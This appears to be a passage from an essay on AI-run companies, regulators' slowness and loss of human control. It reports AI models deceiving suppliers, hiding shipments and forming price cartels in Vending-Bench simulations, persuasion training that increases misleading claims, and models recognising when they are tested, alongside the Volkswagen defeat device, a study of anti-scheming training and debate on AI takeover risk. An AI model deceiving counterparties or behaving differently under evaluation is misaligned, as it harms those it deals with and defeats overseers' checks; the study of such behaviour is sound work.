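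People stepped in to prevent several mistakes. The two AIs were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage. Anthropic always required human approval for the shopkeeper's stock purchases.

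Researchers can run a simulated shop hundreds of times under the same conditions, which they can't do with a real one in a lunchroom. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. Its score is the money it has at the end. Some suppliers try to exploit the model, and deliveries can arrive late, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average of just over $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515.

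Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 Opus 5 made. Andon Labs also had the three models in the title compete in four games, with their vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
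| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three models deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have chosen GPT-6 Sol without learning how it treated suppliers. Deception may be less profitable outside a simulation, though, because a real supplier who notices it can stop delivering or sue.

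None of the three fixed prices with its rivals, but earlier models had, much like the pricing software that learned to keep prices high. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The model also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Price-fixing deals can be unstable. In a test described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

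In 2026, Andon Labs also put AI agents in charge of real shops. One agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and closed deals with other businesses, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence. It also accepted a loss on one event for publicity. Businesses this small can't show whether AI could manage a thousand employees. None of these tests had an AI manager compete with a human one, the contest that matters most for the argument about speed.

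### When customers send AI to shop

A company with a fast AI seller may gain much more if its customers also use AI. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers used AI agents to shop, and restaurants and building contractors used them to sell. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The customer's gain was that value minus the price paid. When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

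The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and even worse when they had more options. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

They also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third offer; in GPT-4.1's most balanced result, it took the first 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. The stronger models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so a seller gained by answering quickly rather than by ranking high. A restaurant whose manager approved every offer by hand would therefore have made very few sales.

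Taking the first offer can be expensive, but only if the offers differ. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps explain why more choice led to worse purchases. This supports the premise that the faster side can win with a worse decision, but the advantage of speed may not last. Customers lose money when their agents choose badly, so they have a reason to use agents that wait a minute and compare offers. On a stock exchange, by contrast, investors can't end the race by waiting, because the exchange sets the rules.

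### What happens when AI learns from sales

A company can also train its AI on the messages that sold best. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people, who each explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to produce the winning message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what these people would think. The table gives some results for the second method. A model no more persuasive than before would win 50% of its contests against the original version.

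| Task and model | Contests won after training | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Spreads disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Spreads disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Spreads disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which wasn't in the product description. The sales training also worked on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons.

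The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the two numbers come from different training methods. Most messages were also still honest after training. A rise from 2.3% to 2.6% would mean three more misleading pitches in every thousand, which a manager reading a sample would almost certainly miss. A company that sends ten million pitches a year would send about 30,000 more misleading ones.

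The training in this experiment rewarded whatever persuaded the audience, and false claims sometimes did, so no manager had to decide to deceive anyone. A manager would see the better sales figures within days, but might not see the complaints until after several more rounds of training.

### AI companies that use AI to improve AI

AI laboratories probably learn faster than any other companies, because each model they build can help build the next one. They need many chips, but they don't have to retool a factory for every new version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much this was speeding up Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees.

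METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines the models' scores on many tests and is now rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the 1.9 figure to 1.4.

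METR tentatively guessed that AI's help explains about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without that help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of about 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". The work people still do is therefore the likely next target for automation. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast, they finish a project 1.8 times as fast, and the other work then takes 89% of their time. To go much faster, a laboratory has to speed up how it chooses experiments and interprets results,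 which is where its researchers exercise most of their judgement.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Some informed observers had expected much less acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

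Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing the methods could indeed speed up the race, but competition therefore gives a laboratory a good reason to withhold the facts that people most need to judge how fast it is progressing. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

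Even a company that monitors its own pace may notice a change late. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### What the law asks of a board

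Most of the largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires every director to be a natural person. An AI therefore can't sit on the board, although it can do most of a chief executive's work. The board must direct the company's business, and it may delegate much of that work but can't give up its responsibility for it.

Delaware law gives boards wide latitude to delegate management without treating it as abdication. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a company had promised its chief executive large payments if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. A shareholder argued that the directors had given up their power because they could no longer afford to use it. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because the contract didn't formally stop the directors from overruling him. A board that could overrule its AI only at ruinous cost might pass the same test, even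 though it would have lost effective control.

Courts also look at how a board reaches its decisions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. A year later, Delaware let companies protect their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies now do. Directors still risk paying if they act in bad faith, for instance by making no attempt to monitor a serious danger.

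If AI brought a board twenty times as many proposals as its managers do, the directors would have three minutes for each instead of an hour. They would probably approve general policies and leave the individual decisions to the AI, which the law allows. They could keep effective control if the policies set firm limits on spending, debt and new markets, and if someone checked that the AI followed the policies.

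The law may also give directors a reason to approve what the AI proposes. If directors lose money after following a detailed analysis, they can show that they were well informed, but if they rejected it on a hunch, shareholders will ask why. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, officers and carefully chosen experts. It's unclear whether an AI could count as an expert, because the statute refers to a "person", but an officer could present the AI's report as her own.

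Company law requires a board to be informed and to act in good faith, but does little else to stop it from approving everything an AI proposes. A board can adopt stronger safeguards itself. It can ask for the options the AI rejected, or pay a separate team to analyse large proposals using the team's own data. It can also give a few managers authority to run part of the business without AI, for comparison. All of these cost money and take time, and a board with a fast competitor will feel pressure to drop them.

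Some businesses may not need a board at all. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law on limited liability companies, which are more flexible than corporations, lets an agreement bind a company to follow a program's decisions. The human owner could then leave. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this.

### Whether organisations will set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving fast and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers tasks with checkable answers,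 while most of a manager's work is open-ended.

Surveys suggest that companies have been slow to adopt AI. In autumn 2025, only about one in ten US companies told the Census Bureau they had recently used it to produce goods or services. According to Eurostat, the share of EU companies with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. A 2025 McKinsey survey found that 88% of organisations used AI somewhere, but no more than 10% were expanding their use of AI agents in any one business function. These figures are about a year old and probably too low by now. Even so, most of this use was for tasks far from management, such as drafting emails, rather than for decisions about a company's future.

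Some suppliers also expect customers to want human control. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must let people shut them down, and must leave a task unfinished if finishing it would require getting around a rule. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

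A company using such a model could always stop it, but might not know when to. If a rival's model finishes tasks that Microsoft's model abandons, some customers will switch. Whether enough customers stay depends on how much they fear the liability and embarrassment of an AI that breaks rules. Large companies with a lot to lose may well prefer the cautious model, but a start-up with less at stake may not.

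Start-ups are also the main reason to doubt that human control will be protected by organisations being slow to adopt AI. An old company has to retrain its staff and rebuild its systems, but a new one can start with AI managers. If companies that don't automate their management fall behind, as *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* assumes, new firms could take over a market even if no existing company automated its own.

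Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that almost all productivity growth in American retail in the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. But most of the gain came from new branches of large national chains, not from new companies. If automated businesses spread the same way, many of them will belong to established companies whose human directors can choose how much to delegate to AI.

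New companies don't have to reorganise a workforce, but they still face delays in getting permits, loans, suppliers and customers who trust them. A new bank needs a licence, and a new drug needs trials, whoever manages the company. Online shops and software companies need much less from outsiders, so an automated newcomer could overtake its rivals in those industries within a few years, while hospitals and power companies would have much longer to adapt.

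## Firms against regulators

Officials might keep some control over an automated company that has overtaken its rivals, even after its managers have lost theirs, because the company still has to obey the law. But officials usually have to find out what the company is doing, prove it and sometimes write a new rule, and the company can keep changing in the meantime.

### The loop and its delays

Suppose an online lender adds a confusing fee to its loans. The regulator notices the complaints, investigates and writes a rule against such fees. The lender then redesigns its loans to get around the rule, and the loop starts again. The delays in the table are invented for illustration.

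| Step | Delay without AI | Where AI saves time |
|---|---|---|
| The lender changes its loans | 3 months | The lender can design and test new fees in weeks |
| The regulator notices | 4 months | The regulator can sort complaints and scan prices daily |
| The regulator gathers evidence | 5 months | The regulator can search millions of documents, though the lender can also produce more of them |
| A new rule takes effect | 18 months | Drafting gets faster, but consultations, votes and appeals mostly don't |
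| The lender adapts | 3 months | The lender can search the rule for gaps on the day it comes out |

The rule takes effect 27 months after the fee appeared. If the lender changes its loans every three months, it has brought out nine new versions by then, six of them during the 18 months it takes to make the rule. Suppose AI helps both sides. The regulator needs only one month to notice the fee and one to gather evidence, so the rule takes effect after 20 months. But if the lender can now change its loans every month, it has brought out 20 new versions by then instead of nine.

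The regulator could save more time by cutting consultations and appeals, but these let people challenge its mistakes. It can also write more general rules. The lender can evade a ban on "express processing fees" by renaming the fee, whereas a duty to show borrowers the full cost of a loan also covers fees nobody has thought of yet. Someone still has to decide whether each new fee breaks the rule, so some of the delay moves from writing rules to enforcing them.

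The EU's AI Act shows how long the process can take. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models before the act was published in July 2024. An amendment this year gave companies another 16 months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply. It didn't change the content of those rules, including the duty of human oversight, according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on time, on 2 August 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the act demands too much of companies, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that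 the EU only bought itself time.

### Obeying the letter of the rule

Tax advisers found gaps in rules long before they had AI. After the US authorities disallowed a tax shelter called BOSS and changed their audits to detect it, a variant called "Son of BOSS" appeared that the new audits missed. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computer model in which tax schemes and audits evolve against each other.

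The test case was a real type of tax scheme in which each transaction looks legal by itself. A Mr Jones owns nearly all of a hotel worth $200 through a chain of partnerships. If the partnership that holds the hotel sells it, he owes tax on a gain of $79. So a family trust that he controls first buys the stake in that partnership with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honour. The tax rules then let the trust treat its share of the hotel as having cost $198, so the sale produces no taxable gain.

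In the model, the evaders vary the sequence of transactions (who exchanges what with whom). The auditors vary how they divide one point of suspicion among kinds of events, such as a sale between linked parties or payment by promissory note. The total is fixed because real auditors can't investigate everything. The suspicion assigned to the events in a scheme gives its audit score, s, which represents the chance of an audit. If the scheme creates a deductible loss of d, the evader scores d(1 − s) and the auditor scores the negative of that. With a loss of $80 and an audit score of 0.25, the evader scores 60, but this falls to 20 if the auditors shift their attention and the audit score rises to 0.75.

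The program copies the schemes and audit rules that score well, makes random changes and repeats this for 100 generations. Hemberg and colleagues ran three experiments, each 100 times. In the first, the auditors could not detect Mr Jones's scheme. The evaders discovered it in 34% of the runs, and it then became the dominant scheme. In the second, the auditors could watch for every profitable scheme, and the evaders failed. In the third, the auditors always had to leave one kind of event unwatched. The evaders switched to schemes that used that event, the auditors started watching for it, and this left another kind unwatched. New schemes spread faster than the auditors adapted to them.

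The third experiment was designed to produce such cycles, and its model includes only a few kinds of asset and a small part of tax law. Companies and auditors also evolve for the same number of generations, so the model can't show what happens if companies adapt faster. But it suggests that auditors' limited attention is enough to keep evasion going even when neither side is faster. AI might therefore help auditors more by letting them watch more things than by letting them react sooner.

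Language models can now look for tax strategies themselves. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme asked models to check known strategies, fill in missing steps and invent new strategies, and one strategy was entirely new. This is a single result, and a strategy that looks sound may still lose in court. The researchers hope that tax agencies will use such models to find abuse first. Lawmakers could also run them on a draft law before passing it, but an adviser would need to find only one gap that they had missed.

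Tax authorities have two defences that don't depend on speed. Under the economic substance doctrine in American law, a court can disallow transactions that have no purpose except to save tax, even if the scheme is new. Authorities can also collect the money later. By March 2005, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had recovered $3.2 billion from people who had used the Son of BOSS tax shelter, mostly years earlier. Even a company that changes its conduct every week, and so escapes rules against its earlier products, can be penalised later for breaking a general rule, provided that the records survive and it can still pay.

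### Passing the test and failing on the road

Volkswagen deceived regulators for years without AI. From late 2008, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

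Detecting Volkswagen's cheating took the longest. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had made by driving the company's diesel cars with testing equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company confessed in September 2015, 16 months after the measurements were published, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models. The emissions limit was a good rule, but the cars could recognize the test used to enforce it. The regulators' strongest power over Volkswagen was that it couldn't sell new models without their permission.

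AI models can also tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Test results can be misleading if an AI model recognizes that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. Covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also recognized more often that it was in a test, which may explain part of the improvement. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and two of the company's employees went to prison in the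 United States. An AI company could pass an audit with a model that behaves worse in use without anyone there intending or noticing it.

The remedy is similar to the one that worked for cars. Officials can examine a random sample of what a system did for real customers, as well as its answers to a standard test. This requires access to the company's records.

### Moving, lobbying and hiding the evidence

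A company can also move to escape a regulator. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving Uber cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor had welcomed them. Uber's fatal crash of March 2018 happened there, and the governor suspended the company's tests eight days later. Arizona's welcome fits Critch's assumption that governments loosen rules to attract business, but the suspension shows that a visible death can quickly reverse the policy.

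Moving abroad doesn't help a company avoid regulation if it still wants to sell in the country it left. The EU's AI Act covers systems sold in the EU wherever their developers are based, and few large companies would give up that market. But if a laboratory uses its best models only for its own research, a foreign regulator has no sales to block.

Companies also try to change rules before they take effect. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of the fakes, and one college student on the other side submitted 7.7 million with simple software.

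Many of those comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same text. In 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss used a language model to write 1,001 different comments on a health care proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then withdrew them. US agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count them, so a million messages that make the same point should have no more effect than one letter. But a million varied messages could still make a single letter hard to find, or convince a nervous politician that the public is angry.

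The lobbying that has most affected AI law so far is more ordinary. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bipartisan proposal, and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Companies don't always lobby for weaker rules, though. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside reviews.

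Firms can slow regulators down by controlling what regulators see. From 2014, Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify city inspectors, partly from their credit cards and locations. When these inspectors opened the app to catch illegal rides, it showed them cars that didn't exist, and no driver came.

Outsiders see only what an AI laboratory chooses to show them, so it doesn't need to fake anything. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, points out that the public doesn't always see the laboratories' most advanced systems. In a 16 September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that companies set the limits of voluntary transparency. METR's redacted November report on Anthropic supports that complaint, even though Anthropic had gone further than the law required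 by giving METR access.

### Who loses from delay

Regulators have legal powers that make up for some of their slowness. They can demand records, as Britain's financial regulator did to study trading races. They can also stop an activity while they investigate, as in a trading halt, and they may be able to make a company prove its product is safe.

This last power changes who benefits from delay. If the lender earns $1 million a month from its confusing fee, it makes $27 million before the rule takes effect, and each month it prolongs the investigation earns it another $1 million. If it needed permission before charging the fee, it would earn nothing from it until the regulator was satisfied, so it would have a reason to answer questions quickly.

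The best-known example is thalidomide. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell the drug, and Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept asking for better evidence of its safety. By the end of 1961, doctors in other countries had linked it to severe birth defects. Kelsey had been able to hold up approval without proving that the drug was dangerous.

Such caution also makes patients wait for drugs that turn out to be good, and requiring a new application for every change would be unworkable for software that changes weekly. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices that use AI. Under guidance it completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe in advance which changes it plans to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again, but unplanned changes still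 have to wait. Officials then review the limits of change instead of each version, much as a trading firm can set its maximum loss before the market opens.

### Regulators with AI of their own

Several governments already use AI for enforcement. In a 2022 trial, France's tax office ran image-recognition software on aerial photographs of nine départements and found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, worth about €10 million in tax. The US Treasury said that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year.

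Large companies are harder targets than swimming pools because they can change their structure frequently. In 2023, the IRS announced that AI had helped it choose 75 of the largest US partnerships for audits, with average assets of more than $10 billion. Software can suggest whom to audit, but people have to carry out the audit and defend it in court. In early 2025, the IRS lost almost a third of its revenue agents, who conduct audits, according to its inspector general.

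A regulator that automates carelessly can do great harm. The Dutch tax authority used risk-scoring software to help select childcare benefit claims for checks, and officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many had to repay sums that ruined them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials under pressure to catch fraud faster can therefore lose effective control of their own decisions, just as companies under competitive pressure can.

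Regulators may also become dependent on the companies they oversee. Google helped develop the French pool-finding software less than three years after it paid nearly €1 billion to settle a tax dispute with France. Nobody has suggested that this affected the search for pools, but the conflict of interest would be more serious if an agency used an AI laboratory's model to investigate that laboratory. The agency would have to trust the model to find evidence against its maker, and the Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude suggests that the agency could not switch suppliers quickly. It could reduce the risk by using models from two competing companies or by running an open model on its own computers, though the open model would probably be somewhat less capable than the systems under investigation.

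### Four remedies compared

If a company needs a licence before it can release a model, delay hurts the company. But the regulator has to be able to judge the application. According to a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), required tests would constrain companies only to the extent that the government's testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the staff and tools to keep up with each release. According to the same paper, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading laboratories. A release licence also doesn't cover models that a laboratory uses only internally.

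Evaluators who work inside a company can see those models, which shortens the two steps of noticing and gathering evidence. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. But access isn't enough. A US banking regulator had examiners stationed at Wells Fargo while the bank's staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The regulator's own review found that the examiners had learned of 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and failed to follow them up properly.

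Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The government would set the results these regulators must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate, and each AI company would have to hire a regulator. The regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods of oversight, so they could adopt new technology faster than a government agency.

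An early version of the FRONTIER Act relied on this idea, and the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defended it by calling private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives a better reason: the necessary tests don't exist yet, and somebody has to invent them quickly.

Companies that hire their own regulators may choose the most lenient ones. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which shows that this problem is real but can be reduced. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid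 them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

A smokestack is easier to recheck than an AI model, because inspectors agree on how to measure smoke. How the government pays private regulators also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled a market in which regulators earn a reward only for catching unsafe behaviour. In the model, companies learn to behave just well enough for current scrutiny, and regulators have little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators steadily and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught.

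Liability does not depend on regulators keeping up with product changes, because a company has to pay for the harm it causes no matter which version of its product was responsible. The Institute for Security and Technology believes liability would give the other duties consequences, but says that policymakers still have to turn the principle into a workable standard. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost others $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would not spend $200 million to remove the risk, even though that would prevent $1 billion in expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount that insurers could pay.

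### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
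|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions by models that harm others |

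The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, also covers models that a company uses only internally. It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. None of them would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risks. The July version also put the burden of proof on the government. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against a model but would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

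Congress turned a draft of the FRONTIER Act into a formal bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but more than four months later it had not become law. In Massachusetts, the state senate voted in July to require independent tests of the most capable models, but negotiators from the two chambers were still discussing the wider bill in December. The bill will lapse if they don't finish by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The White House has moved faster, giving leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

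The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with learning speed. It would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require companies to keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Whether people kept effective control would depend on what CAISI counted as meaningful oversight.

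Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If a laboratory replaces its best model every three months, it would go through six generations before the evaluators started work. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but until the evaluators started, the Secretary would have to rely largely on the companies to learn that a halt was necessary.

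## Whether AI that obeys its owners would be enough

Slow inspectors and overloaded directors would matter less if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. Airline passengers can't judge what the pilot is doing, but few feel they have lost control of their journey, because the plane takes them where they want to go. If an automated company served its shareholders that well, they might lose nothing by letting it make every decision.

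*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. It argues that the danger to humanity's future begins when people permanently lose those means. Airline passengers, for example, can choose another airline next time, but it is less clear what the owners of automated companies could do.

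### What an obedient company does with its profits

Commenting on Critch's 2021 post about the production web, Christiano asked why an aligned company would use its resources against its shareholders. He accepted that competition would make automated companies produce a lot and reinvest most of what they earned. But he wrote that this "doesn't say anything about what the society does with the ultimate proceeds". He argued that an aligned company could automate everything, trade with the other automated companies and grow as fast as they do, and still pay its shareholders when they asked. If food or clean air ran short, it would try as hard to secure them for its owners as it tries to secure electricity for its factories. Christiano concluded that the companies in Critch's story were simply misaligned.

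Critch answered with a story about a company run by an automated chief executive. At first, the board of directors meets with it regularly, and the directors' comments keep its decisions close to what they want. Then they notice that the meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so they tell the AI to act without them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but nobody arranges a deal, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. The AI follows its instructions throughout, yet the company drifts away from what its owners wanted. Critch thought such competition would favour "entities with no plan for what to do with resources" except to acquire more.

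Christiano replied that such a chief executive is misaligned, because an agent that takes your property and returns it only if you check every day isn't working for you. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree and observed that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, and the losses compounded, almost nothing would be left. But the losses compound only if nobody corrects them. One long meeting a year might be enough to correct them, unless the company's rivals move so fast that it can't spare the time even for that.

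The two agreed that, in the long run, supporting people would take a tiny share of what an automated economy produced, and that an AI can serve its owner well and still fail to strike a deal with a rival's AI. They disagreed about how much damage such failures could do in the meantime. Critch put the chance that a race between two or more cultures would lead to human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI at about 3% at most.

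Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. A handful of governments control most of the world's wealth and weapons, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries over much less than survival. If aligned AI advisers told these governments' leaders that competition was about to kill everyone, the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement.

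Another commenter suggested that a war could still happen if leaders overestimated how well their AI systems understood military bargaining, and the systems recommended automatic threats in good faith. If a threat failed, the fighting would move too fast for anyone to step in. Shulman doubted that leaders would give so much control to systems that couldn't foresee this. His doubt is reasonable for superintelligent advisers, but the US military came to rely on Maven when it was still worse than human analysts at recognizing objects.

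### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano's view builds on an idea from his earlier piece, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). He wrote that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, people with comparable resources can do something similar and gain about as much. They would use their own aligned AI to acquire "flexible" influence, such as money, machines and knowledge, and decide later what to use it for.

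Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group copied the AI's strategy, people should end up with about 99% of the influence. They could do even better by working together against the AI.

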